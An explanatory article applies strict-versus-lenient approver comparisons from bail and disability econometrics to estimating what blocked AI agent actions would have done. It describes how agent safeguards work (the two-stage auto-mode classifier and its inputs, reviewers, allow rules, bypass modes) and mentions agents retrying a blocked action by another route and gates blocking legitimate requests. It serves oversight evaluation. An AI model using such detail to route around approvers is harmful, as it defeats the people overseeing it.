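# Using differences between strict and lenient approvers to estimate what blocked AI agent actions would have done

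## What stays unknown when an agent's action is blocked?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run shell commands, edit files, send messages or call web services on a user's behalf. Some of these actions do damage. An agent asked to tidy up may delete a database that other people depend on, or upload a confidential report to a public site. Most agent products therefore have an *approver* check proposed actions before they run. The approver may be the user, a hired reviewer, a second model or a list of rules.

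When an approver blocks an agent's action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, because an action's consequences can be recorded only if it runs. This makes safeguards hard to judge. If a hundred actions are blocked in a day, the list of blocks doesn't show whether the classifier prevented a hundred accidents or interrupted a hundred pieces of routine work.

Economists faced the same problem with defendants who are denied bail, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have skipped the court date. They partly solved it by comparing strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases. The lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have held, and the courts know how those people behaved. Approvers of agent actions also vary in strictness, so the same comparison may work for agents. How well it works depends on a few assumptions, some of which look doubtful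 for agents.

### How agent actions get approved

The simplest approval arrangement is the permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the *permission modes* page of its documentation. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found that 15 used approval at runtime, 16 let users set boundaries in advance, such as permitted directories, and 14 accepted written policies.

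Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, from March, put the figure at 93%. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also suspects that many people approve by reflex, since users reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude presents for approval. Similarly, Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Amazon's coding agent Kiro approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample.

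Many actions never reach a prompt. An allow rule approves a class of commands in advance, and by June 2026 about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written one for the shell, often one broad enough to match almost any command. Users can also turn off permission checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions in the sample started with the equivalent setting.

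In a newer arrangement, a model reviews actions instead of the user. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for most subscribers in August 2026, applies the user's own rules first. Reads, and edits inside the working directory, then mostly go ahead without review. Other actions, chiefly shell commands and network requests, go to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two stages. In the first, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. It produces a single token, either block or allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage gives the classifier the same input and has it reason step by step before deciding. The first stage takes little compute but raises many false alarms, most of which the second clears. If the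 block stands, Claude receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer, a separate agent that rules on actions that would leave the sandbox, the closed-off environment where most commands run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex continued by a safer path in four of the seven cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. Nobody knows what the seven denied actions would have done if they had run.

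An approver's *leniency* is the share of comparable proposed actions that it lets through. The 97% and 99% approval rates don't measure this, because the two approvers see different kinds of actions. A Claude Code prompt may concern a harmless file edit, while every action that reaches the Codex reviewer has already hit a boundary. The reviewer could therefore be stricter and still have the higher approval rate.

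### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this gap its usual name, *selective labels*. Data have selective labels when outcomes are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The paper's main example is bail, where only defendants whom the judge released can fail to appear in court.

Lending has the same structure. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a company that wanted to know whether a machine-learning system could improve on its loan officers. He could easily check the cases where the system was stricter than the officers, because the officers had made those loans and the repayment data showed whether the borrowers defaulted. But he had no repayment data for applicants whom the officers had refused and the system would have accepted. Similarly, agent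 logs can show what a stricter safeguard would have prevented among the actions that ran, but on their own they don't show the outcomes of the extra actions that a looser safeguard would let through.

Four symbols are enough to state the problem exactly.

- **Y\*** is potential harm. It equals 1 if the action would cause harm if it ran, and 0 if it would not. Every proposed action has a Y\*, including the ones that never run.
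- **D** is the decision: 1 if the approver lets the action run, 0 if the approver blocks it.
- **Z** is the approver who gets the action.
- **Y** is observed harm, and Y = D × Y\*.

Notation varies across the literature. D'Amour uses D = 1 for a refusal, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses Z in place of D in the same product.

When an action is approved (D = 1), the recorded harm Y equals Y\*, the harm the action causes if it runs. When an action is blocked, Y is 0 whatever Y\* is, so a recorded zero can mean either that a harmless action ran or that a disastrous one was blocked.

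### Why approved actions are a poor guide to blocked ones

One could try to fill the gap by applying the harm rate of approved actions to the blocked ones. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 similar proposed actions, approves 900 and blocks 100. Nine of the approved actions (1%) cause harm. At that rate, one of the 100 blocked actions would have caused harm, and the reviewer would seem not to be worth its cost.

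The trouble shows when the overall rate of potential harm is split into its parts, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(Y\* = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0)

With the reviewer's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × (unknown). The log supplies every term except the last, which is the harm rate among blocked actions. The log is therefore consistent with any overall rate from 0.9%, if none of the 100 blocked actions was dangerous, to 10.9%, if all of them were.

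A reviewer tries to block the actions that look dangerous instead of choosing at random, so the 1% harm rate among approved actions may be a poor guess for the 100 blocked ones. If 31 of those 100 would have caused harm, the reviewer prevented 31 accidents and made 69 needless interruptions, and the 1% estimate is too low by a factor of 31.

Some evidence suggests that even inattentive approvers block dangerous actions more often than ordinary ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, their refusal rate was several times the 3% of everyday prompts that Claude Code users reject. The comparison is rough because the testers were not working on their own projects. If it holds, blocked actions are more dangerous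 than approved ones even when the approver pays little attention, and the harm rate of approved actions understates what the blocks prevented. A similar error occurs in lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresent the algorithms' accuracy for everyone who applies.

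A more careful analyst would match each blocked action with similar approved ones, such as the same command on the same type of file. With human approvers, this fails because the log omits some of their reasons. A user may block the deletion of a branch because she remembers that it holds a colleague's unfinished work. D'Amour calls such unrecorded factors "intangibles". A classifier decides only from its inputs, which an analyst can recover and use to rerun it on old cases. But it tends to give similar inputs the same answer, so few approved actions closely resemble the ones it blocks.

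### What a count of blocks leaves out

Researchers can count blocks when outcomes are missing, but the count reveals little about those outcomes, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) show and openly acknowledge in *POLAR*. POLAR is a gate for agents that do simulated customer-service work. Before a call that would change something, it searches a hand-written catalogue for steps that could undo the change and scores the resulting sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

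Across six models and three domains (airline, retail and telecom), POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions, and Kang and colleagues sorted all of them by reason. In 910 cases, the search found no way to undo the action. In 833, the action had an effect outside the system, which the catalogue treats as irreversible. The remaining two exceeded the search's depth limit. Nobody had labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so it is unknown how many would have hurt anyone, and Kang and colleagues decline to estimate the harm prevented or the share of mistaken blocks.

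Some details suggest that the share of mistaken blocks was not small. The most frequently blocked retail calls included returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers legitimately ask for. Task reward, the benchmark's measure of whether the agent did its job, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In a separate test on airline tasks, a cut-down gate that vetoed almost every change raised the reward by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full version. The difference is well within the noise, but the gain may have come mostly from refusing many calls rather than from refusing the right ones.

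Kang and colleagues worked with synthetic databases, so someone could in principle run the blocked calls on a copy and see what damage they do. This is rarely possible on a live system. There is no harmless way to test an action that sends money or publishes a file, and running it would risk the harm that people blocked it to avoid.

### The same kind of action before two approvers

In a natural experiment, something a researcher would have liked to vary has already varied on its own. Here, reviewers already differ in strictness. Suppose the reviewer who approved 900 of 1,000 actions has a colleague who approves 960 of another 1,000 of the same kind. About 60 actions of a sort the first reviewer would have blocked have now run, and any harm they did has been recorded. If the colleague's 1,000 actions led to more harm in total, the additional harm came from the additional approved actions.

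A *marginal action* is one that a lenient approver would approve and a strict one would block. The comparison gives information only about marginal actions, so it doesn't help estimate what the 40 actions that the colleague also blocked would have done. An *always-blocked action* is one that every approver in the data would block.

Economists call this a leniency, judge or examiner design. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for the method, describes it as using the measured leniency of the decision-makers as an instrument. An *instrument* changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Here it is Z, the approver who gets the action. Actions must go to approvers at random, or nearly so, because otherwise the colleague may have had the safer thousand. The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that the approver affects the outcome only by approving or blocking. *Monotonicity*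 is the assumption that a stricter approver would block everything a more lenient one would.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a leniency design to the approval of agent actions. The method's track record comes from human decision-makers, above all judges. The closest work on agents is *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a predictor that uses little compute to estimate whether a tool call or a stretch of computation is worth running. Only candidates above a threshold run, and the predictor learns from their outcomes. This produces selective labels of the kind described above, because the rejected candidates have no outcomes to learn from. But the proposal aims to save computing power and does not consider harm, and it does not compare strict gates with lenient ones to estimate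 what the rejected candidates would have yielded.

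## How does comparing strict and lenient approvers reveal the harm in blocked actions?

Suppose a company randomly assigns each action its agents propose to one of two approvers, and each approver gets 10,000 actions. The strict approver lets 9,000 run, and 18 cause harm. The lenient approver lets 9,700 run, and 53 cause harm.

| | Strict approver | Lenient approver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
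| Actions received | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Actions approved | 9,000 | 9,700 | 700 |
| Harms recorded | 18 | 53 | 35 |

The lenient approver let 700 more actions run, and 35 more harms followed. If the extra actions caused the extra harms, 35 of those 700 actions did harm, a rate of 5%.

Because actions were assigned at random, the strict approver's 10,000 should contain about as many marginal actions as the lenient approver's, with about the same rate of harm. So about 700 of the strict approver's 1,000 blocks stopped actions that the lenient approver would have let through, and about 35 of those actions would have done harm. The other 300 are always-blocked actions, whose outcomes stay unknown.

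Neither approver's log shows the 5% on its own. The harm rate among the strict approver's approved actions is 0.2%, which would predict only 1.4 harms among the 700 marginal actions. The lenient approver's rate is 0.55%, which would predict about four. The lenient approver's log includes the marginal actions but doesn't distinguish them from the 9,000 safer ones. Subtracting the strict approver's totals from the lenient approver's gives the number of marginal actions and the number of harms they caused, without identifying which actions they were. Bail researchers call this gap between average and marginal cases the infra-marginality problem, and *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) uses differences between judges to get around it.

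### Deriving the formula

Each of the three assumptions serves a different purpose in this calculation. Let D(strict) be 1 if the strict approver would let a given action run and 0 if not, and define D(lenient) in the same way. Every action has both values, although only one approver rules on it. E[...] is an average over actions.

The exclusion restriction comes in at the start. Observed harm is Y = D × Y\*, and this product has only one Y\* per action, whoever approves it. That would be wrong if, for example, the lenient approver also watched the agent more closely and caught some damage in time. It would also be wrong if harm followed a block, say because the agent tried a worse route to the same goal. If neither happens, the average observed harm among the strict approver's actions is

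E[Y | Z = strict] = E[D(strict) × Y\* | Z = strict]

Random assignment removes the condition on the right. The actions that went to the strict approver are a random sample of all actions, so their average is what the strict approver would have produced on the whole stream:

E[Y | Z = strict] = E[D(strict) × Y\*]

In the example, the strict approver's harm rate is 18 in 10,000 assigned actions, or 0.0018, and the lenient approver's is 0.0053. Random assignment makes the two approval rates, 0.90 and 0.97, comparable. Without it, some of the 35 additional harms might come from the lenient approver receiving a more dangerous batch. If ten of them did, the harm rate of the marginal actions would be 25 in 700, or 3.6%, instead of 5%.

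Subtracting one approver's average from the other's gives

E[Y | Z = lenient] − E[Y | Z = strict] = E[(D(lenient) − D(strict)) × Y\*]

When the two approvers agree on an action, the inner bracket is 0 and the action drops out. This removes the 9,000 actions that both would approve, along with their 18 harms, and the 300 always-blocked actions, whatever harm those would have done.

Where the approvers disagree, the bracket could be 1 or −1. It is −1 if the strict approver would allow something that the lenient one would block. Monotonicity rules this out, so the bracket is 1 for marginal actions and 0 for all others. The right-hand side is then the share of marginal actions multiplied by their average Y\*. The share of marginal actions is simply the difference in approval rates, so dividing by it leaves the quantity of interest:

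E[Y\* | marginal action] = (E[Y | Z = lenient] − E[Y | Z = strict]) / (E[D | Z = lenient] − E[D | Z = strict])

With the example's numbers, this is 0.0035 / 0.07 = 0.05.

A share must lie between 0 and 1, which gives a simple check on the result. If the lenient approver's actions had caused fewer harms in total than the strict approver's, the ratio would be negative, and either chance or a failed assumption would have to explain it. *Leniency Designs* recommends checks of this type but warns that they probably catch only gross violations of monotonicity, so an estimate of 5% could still be wrong even though it passes.

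### The local average treatment effect

The formula is a special case of a theorem that Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. They studied treatments, such as military service or a training programme, whose effects differ from person to person. Earlier results required a group whose chance of getting the treatment was zero or approached zero. Imbens and Angrist showed that two groups with different chances are enough.

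In their notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Their first condition is that both potential outcomes, and the decisions that would follow from each value of the instrument, are independent of the instrument. This combines random assignment with the exclusion restriction. They point out that random assignment alone doesn't guarantee it, because the instrument might still affect the outcome by another path. The instrument must also change the treatment rate, which for approvers means that they differ in leniency. Their second condition is monotonicity. Under these conditions, the difference in average outcomes divided by the difference in treatment rates equals

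E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated under one value of the instrument but not under the other]

They called this the *local average treatment effect*, or LATE, because it is an average over *compliers*, the people whose treatment depends on the instrument. One of their examples is the Vietnam draft lottery, which randomly assigned men numbers that set their priority for conscription. Comparing men with low and high numbers gives the effect of service on earnings for those who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. It doesn't measure the effect on men who would have volunteered anyway.

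For agent actions, running is the treatment and the marginal actions are the compliers. The theorem gives an effect, harm if the action runs minus harm if it doesn't, so finding Y\* also requires knowing Y(0), the harm if the action doesn't run. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, does this for bail. A detained defendant cannot commit pretrial misconduct, so Y(0) is 0 and the effect of release equals the defendant's potential for misconduct, which Hull also writes as Y\*. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, list other settings where one of the two outcomes is known in advance. In a study of child welfare, for example, a child in foster care cannot suffer further mistreatment in the original home.

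A blocked action likewise causes none of the harm it would have caused if it had run. If blocking sometimes causes harm itself, the theorem still holds as long as that harm doesn't depend on which approver blocked the action. The 5% would then be the harm from running the marginal actions minus the harm from blocking them.

Imbens and Angrist also discussed a case much like that of two approvers, in which two officials screen applicants for a social programme. They found the first condition plausible, but thought monotonicity unlikely to hold if the officials weigh several criteria, and concluded that their theorem couldn't be used there. The many later studies of judges and examiners rely on monotonicity, which Imbens and Angrist doubted in this setting.

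### Harms prevented and harmless actions blocked

The harm rate of marginal actions can be turned into a balance sheet for strictness. Compared with the lenient approver, the strict one blocks 700 more actions in every 10,000. This prevents 35 harms and stops 665 actions that would have been harmless, or 19 needless blocks for each harm prevented. In general, for N actions:

harms prevented = N × (difference in average observed harm)

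harmless actions blocked = N × (difference in approval rates) − harms prevented

The extra strictness is therefore worthwhile if the average harm is worse than 19 needless blocks. That may be true if the harms are lost databases and each block delays a user by a few seconds, but it's less likely if the harms are misplaced files and each block halts an hour of unattended work.

These figures measure only the difference between the two approvers. The lenient approver also blocks 300 of the 1,000 actions that the strict approver blocks, and anywhere from none to all of those 300 might have been harmful. The strict approver therefore prevented between 35 and 335 harms in total and needlessly blocked between 665 and 965 actions.

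Counting harms also gives a deleted database the same weight as a misplaced file. The theorem doesn't require a yes-or-no outcome, so an analyst who records the cost of each incident can use costs instead of counts. Suppose the strict approver's approved actions caused $2,000 of damage and the lenient approver's caused $37,000. The extra $35,000 averages $50 for each of the 700 marginal actions. Blocking them saves money if the average block costs less than $50 in delay and lost work.

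The same subtraction shows what kinds of actions the approvers disagree about. If the strict approver let 500 deletions run and the lenient one 850, deletions account for 350 of the 700 marginal actions. If 28 of the 35 additional harms came from deletions, the harm rate is 8% for marginal deletions and 2% for the other marginal actions. The company could then keep the strict approver's standard for deletions and be more lenient about other actions. *Leniency Designs* applies this technique to 32,514 patent applications by startups and finds that the applications whose outcome depended on the choice of examiner were mostly typical. For example, 41.5% of them fell in one broad class of technology, compared with 41.0% of all applications.

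### Combining several comparisons

Most organisations that review agent actions at scale would have more than two approvers. Suppose a third approver in the example also receives 10,000 actions and approves 9,400, and 26 harms result. This divides the 700 marginal actions into two groups.

| Comparison | Additional approvals | Additional harms | Harm rate | Harmless actions per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
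| Strict to middle | 400 | 8 | 2% | 49 |
| Middle to lenient | 300 | 27 | 9% | about 10 |
| Strict to lenient | 700 | 35 | 5% | 19 |

All three rates are correct, and they differ because each covers a different set of actions. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005) stress in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation* that when effects vary, different valid instruments applied to the same data will yield estimates of different quantities. It is therefore useful to ask which quantity each instrument identifies.

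With dozens of approvers, researchers usually report one pooled estimate from a regression that uses leniency as the instrument. As *Leniency Designs* explains, this estimate is a weighted average of the comparisons between every pair of approvers. When cases are assigned randomly across the whole pool, each pair's weight is proportional to the squared difference in their leniency multiplied by each approver's share of cases.

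The square comes from the covariance of leniency and harm, which the regression divides by the variance of leniency. The covariance adds up the difference in leniency times the difference in harm over all pairs of approvers. A pair's difference in harm equals its difference in leniency times the harm rate of its marginal actions, so the difference in leniency enters twice. That difference is also the pair's share of marginal actions, so pairs that disagree about many actions count for much more than pairs that disagree about few.

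In the example, the differences in leniency are 4, 3 and 7 percentage points, which gives weights of 16, 9 and 49 when caseloads are equal. The pooled harm rate is

(16 × 2% + 9 × 9% + 49 × 5%) / 74 = 4.8%

This pooled rate is close to the 5% found by counting each marginal action once, but the match depends on how the actions are divided among the approvers. If the strict approver handled 80% of the actions and the others 10% each, the pooled rate would be 4.3%. If the lenient approver handled 80%, it would be 5.5%, even though the approvers' standards and the danger of each action would be the same. A pooled rate reasonably summarizes whether marginal actions are dangerous, but the separate comparisons are better for counting prevented harms.

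Weights also matter when assignment is random only within groups. One team of approvers may get more network requests and another more file edits, even if actions of each type are randomly assigned. The analysis then has to compare approvers within each type of action before combining the results. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, recommend weighting each group by its number of compliers, which here are the marginal actions. Common regressions instead give extra weight to groups where the assignment was more evenly split, because those groups yield more precise estimates.

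An Oregon lottery that let low-income adults apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, illustrates the difference. In the full sample of 23,441 people, every weighting gave an estimate of about one additional outpatient visit in six months. Among 58 people in three-person households, weighting by compliers gave an estimate of 4.0 additional visits, while two standard regressions gave 2.8 and 2.3. All three estimates came from the same data, though they are imprecise because the sample is so small.

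### The marginal harm curve

In the example, marginal actions become more dangerous as leniency rises. Heckman and Vytlacil's framework describes this pattern as a curve. It starts from a ranking of all proposed actions, from most to least readily approved. Let U be an action's place in this ranking, from 0 to 1. An approver with leniency p approves every action with U up to p and blocks the rest. Vytlacil proved in 2002 that, together with a valid instrument, a ranking shared by all approvers is equivalent to monotonicity, so it adds no further assumption.

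The *marginal harm curve* gives the average potential harm at each place in the ranking:

m(u) = E[Y\* | U = u]

Heckman and Vytlacil call the general version the *marginal treatment effect*. To estimate it, one plots each approver's leniency p against the average observed harm among all the actions sent to that approver, blocked ones included. Call this average H(p). It accumulates the harm of every action up to p, so it is the area under the marginal harm curve from 0 to p, and the curve is its slope:

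m(p) = dH(p)/dp

In the example, the number of harms per 10,000 actions is 0 at a leniency of 0, when nothing runs, 18 at 0.90, 26 at 0.94 and 53 at 0.97. The slope averages 0.2% over the first 90% of the ranking, 2% over the next four percentage points and 9% over the next three. The 5% harm rate from the two-approver comparison is the average slope between 0.90 and 0.97.

The shape of the curve indicates whether approvers can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. If they can, they approve the safe ones first and the curve gets steeper. If H(p) were a straight line from the origin, the actions that only lenient approvers let through would be no more dangerous than the rest, and strict approvers would be blocking work without making the approved actions safer on average.

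A rising curve can also change which approver a company should choose. Suppose one harm is as bad as 30 needless blocks. A company that compared only the strict and lenient approvers would prefer the strict one, because moving from lenient to strict adds 19 needless blocks per harm prevented. But the middle approver is better than either. Moving from lenient to middle adds about ten needless blocks per harm prevented, well below 30, while moving from middle to strict adds 49.

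Three approvers give only two slopes within the range where they differ, and the curve could bend in many ways between these points. Analysts with more approvers can compare neighbours in the leniency ranking or fit a smooth curve. *Leniency Designs* cautions that nobody has worked out the statistical properties of these procedures for many decision-makers. Arnold and colleagues used both a pooled estimate and a curve for bail judges. The curve let them weight each judge equally, but estimating it required additional assumptions. The curve also stops at the most lenient approver, so it doesn't cover the always-blocked actions, which make up the last 3% of the ranking of actions in the example.

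### Predicting what a looser policy would do

A company that finds the strict approver too costly might send all actions to the lenient approver instead. Based on the data, it can expect 700 more approvals and 35 more harms for every 10,000 actions moved. This prediction requires random assignment and the exclusion restriction, but not monotonicity, because it relies only on what the lenient approver did with a random sample of the same actions. Monotonicity is needed to interpret the 35 harms divided by the 700 approvals as the harm rate of the marginal actions.

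Alternatively, the company might keep the strict approver and ask for 97% of actions to be approved. The approval rate would then match the lenient approver's, but the strict approver might let different actions through. Of the 1,000 actions that the strict approver now blocks, 700 are marginal, with 35 harms among them, and 300 are always blocked, with unknown outcomes. The additional harms could range from 0 to 335, depending on which 700 of the 1,000 the approver let through and how many of the 300 are harmful. Predicting 35 requires assuming that the shared ranking stays the same under the new instruction, which Heckman and Vytlacil call *policy invariance*.

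Kolesár and colleagues found that this distinction mattered for prosecutors in Massachusetts, who decide whether to pursue minor offences. Their estimates suggest that moving cases to the most lenient tenth of prosecutors would reduce later crime. Another policy would use a quota to make the other prosecutors match that tenth's leniency. To conclude that the quota would also reduce later crime, the researchers had to assume either that prosecutors agree about cases to an implausible degree, or that the effects differ only to a limited extent among the defendants prosecutors disagree on.

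For agents, the assumption is easiest to defend when both approvers are the same classifier with different thresholds. Loosening the threshold doesn't change the classifier's scores, so the additional actions it approves are the ones it had already ranked next. With a human reviewer, or a model working from rewritten instructions, the company would do better to reroute the actions than to ask for more approvals.

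## What has the design shown in bail and disability decisions?

The leniency design became prominent through research on criminal courts. A classic example, according to the World Bank's *Judge leniency IV designs*, is Kling's 2006 study of how prison sentence length affects earnings after release. People with long and short sentences differ in other ways that affect their earnings, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Cases filed at the same place and date were randomly assigned to judges, some of whom sentenced more harshly than others. Kling used 52 judges as instruments for sentence length and found no consistent evidence that longer sentences reduced later employment or earnings.

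Sentence length is a matter of degree, but most later studies look at yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to approving or blocking an action. The decision-maker doesn't have to be a person. In one study that the World Bank describes, the instrument was the ambulance company that answered an emergency call, because companies differ in which hospitals they favour. A classifier that approves agent actions could also serve as the instrument.

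### Disability benefits

US Social Security Disability Insurance pays workers whose impairments keep them from doing substantial work. Economists have long disagreed about how many recipients would work if the programme had turned them down. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied about 2.2 million applications from 2005 and 2006 and the roughly 8,700 examiners who made the first decisions on those applications.

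In most offices, software gave each new case to whichever examiner was available, which managers called a "round robin" or "next in line" system. But some offices sent cases of terminal illness to specialists or gave trainees only certain kinds of conditions, so the researchers compared examiners within the same office and adjusted for the applicant's condition.

They measured an examiner's leniency by the share of awards among that examiner's other cases, so that the applicant's own result was not part of the instrument. The average award rate was 36%, but the strictest 1% of examiners had rates below about 17% and the most lenient 1% had rates above 64%. Some of this spread came from differences in the mix of cases, and adjusting for them cut the standard deviation of examiners' award rates from 10 percentage points to 6. Raw approval rates for agent actions probably also exaggerate differences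 in approvers' strictness.

An examiner's refusal often isn't final, because many applicants appeal and most of those who do eventually win. Maestas and colleagues handled this by using the first examiner's leniency to predict whether the applicant *ultimately* received benefits. Among 2005 applicants, a first examiner with a 10-point higher award rate raised the chance of eventually getting benefits by 2.04 points. It also lowered the chance of working two years later by 0.57 points. If the benefits caused the whole drop in employment, their effect on marginal applicants was

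0.57 / 2.04 = 0.28

or 28 percentage points. The 2006 applicants gave the same figure. This is the ratio used earlier for the two approvers, with benefits in place of approval and employment in place of harm. An analyst of agent logs would need a similar adjustment wherever a user can overrule a block. The first approver would still be the instrument, but the decision that counts is whether the action eventually ran.

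The design estimated a smaller effect of disability benefits on employment than a direct comparison of applicants did. Two years after the decision, 15% of the 2005 applicants who received benefits were working, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, condition and past earnings left a gap of 35 points, while the design's estimate was 28 points. The lower estimate suggests that part of the 35-point gap existed because rejected applicants were more able to work in the first place. Some of the difference may also arise because the design covers only marginal applicants, while the adjusted comparison covers all applicants.

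The estimated share of marginal applicants depends heavily on the most extreme examiners. Maestas and colleagues estimate that the award depended on the first examiner for 23% of applicants, while 57% would have received benefits whichever examiner they got and 20% never would have. The 23% comes from comparing an examiner who allows almost nobody with one who allows everybody. Without the most extreme 1% of examiners at each end, the share falls to just under 11%. If every case went to an examiner of average leniency for the office, only about 2% of applicants would get a different result. A count of marginal agent actions could likewise depend heavily on one reviewer who approves recklessly or one who blocks nearly everything.

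French and Song (2014), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, studied a later stage of the same system by comparing the judges who hear appeals from rejected applicants. They found that benefits reduced labour force participation by 26 percentage points three years after the decision, close to the 28 points at the first stage.

Assignment was closer to random for these judges than for the examiners. US law requires the judges to take cases in rotation "so far as practicable", and the oldest case in an office goes to the judge who most recently finished one. French and Song tested the rotation in the 2012 version of their paper, which describes 1,779,825 cases and 1,497 judges from the 1990s. Applicants' age, education, past earnings, diagnosis and other characteristics explained 3.9% of the variation in who won an appeal, but only 0.02% of the variation in how lenient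 a judge the applicant got. The second figure would be close to zero if assignment were random. A company could run this test on its own logs by checking whether the type of action, the user or the time of day predicts the approver's leniency.

In the appeals data, the design barely changed the estimate. Benefits reduced earnings by an estimated $4,059 a year in the judge comparison and $3,857 in a simple comparison within the same office and day. Selection was evidently a smaller problem at this stage than among first-time applicants. This would have been hard to know in advance, and it gives no reason to trust simple comparisons elsewhere.

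The two studies found different marginal curves. Among first-time applicants, the effect on employment ranged from zero for marginal applicants with the most severe impairments to 50 percentage points for those with the least severe. French and Song, who studied appeals, found that marginal applicants before strict and lenient judges responded about equally. One possible reason is that the clearest cases had left the system before the appeal, so the remaining applicants were harder to tell apart. An organisation whose rules settle the obvious cases before a reviewer sees them might also find a flatter curve.

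Applicants' behavior after a denial also complicates both estimates. French and Song report that over 60% of the applicants whom an appeal judge turns down receive benefits within ten years. Applicants have to stay mostly out of work while they pursue a claim, so a strict decision can reduce employment by prolonging the wait, in addition to its effect through the benefits themselves. A somewhat similar problem could arise with an agent that retries a blocked action by another route, because the first refusal changes what it does next.

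### Bail

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used differences between judges to estimate what detention does to defendants. They found that it makes a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. One explanation is that jail weakens a defendant's position in bargaining with the prosecutor. They also found that detention reduces formal-sector employment but has no net effect on future crime.

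Bail judges were assigned almost, but not completely, at random. For example, hearings after arrests for drunk driving are more common in the evenings and at weekends, so a judge who often works those shifts sees a different mix of defendants and may look lenient or strict for that reason alone. Dobbie and colleagues therefore adjusted for the time and day of the hearing, as the World Bank explains. A study of agent actions would need the same adjustment if its reviewers work shifts, since overnight jobs may involve different commands from daytime coding.

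According to the World Bank, the choice of decision-maker changes the chance of treatment by only 5 to 10 percentage points in many leniency studies. The strict and lenient approvers in the running example differ by 7 points, which is within that range.

Researchers can also use bail records to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is closer to the question about blocked actions. Arnold and colleagues used judges' release tendencies in Miami and Philadelphia to estimate the misconduct rates of marginal defendants, separately by race. If judges release everyone below the same level of risk, marginal black and white defendants should misbehave about equally often. But marginal white defendants had higher rates of misconduct, which means judges held black defendants to a stricter standard. The bias was larger among inexperienced and part-time judges. The same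 method could show whether reviewers are stricter with one agent, or one kind of tool, than the danger justifies.

Other researchers have used differences between bail judges to test an algorithm against judges in New York. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) extrapolates to a world in which judges release every defendant.

### Missing outcomes

In the disability studies, tax records show what both successful and rejected applicants earn, so an economist can compare the two groups without the leniency design. The comparison may be biased because the groups differ in other ways, and the design corrects for that bias.

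Courts can record pretrial misconduct only for defendants whom a judge released, so in bail cases researchers using the design also have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

The difference depends more on the outcome than on the institution. The bail studies include both kinds of outcome, and a study of agents would too.

| Outcome | If the decision-maker says yes | If the decision-maker says no |
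|---|---|---|
| Earnings after a disability decision | Recorded | Recorded |
| Conviction after a bail decision | Recorded | Recorded |
| Missing a court date | Recorded | Cannot happen |
| Harm from an agent's action | Recorded if noticed | Cannot happen |
| Whether the agent finishes its task | Recorded | Recorded |

A blocked action causes no harm, just as a detained defendant can't miss a court date. Because harm without approval is zero, the estimated effect of approval is easier to interpret than the effect of disability benefits on employment. Maestas and colleagues estimated that benefits reduced employment among marginal applicants by 28 percentage points, but they didn't estimate what share of those applicants would have worked without benefits. So they could only bound the proportional fall between 53% and 189%, and a fall of more than 100% is impossible.

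The drawback is that an analyst of blocked actions has less data to check the answer against. Disability researchers can look at how rejected applicants actually fared, but blocked actions have no outcomes to observe, so the analyst has to rely more on the assumptions.

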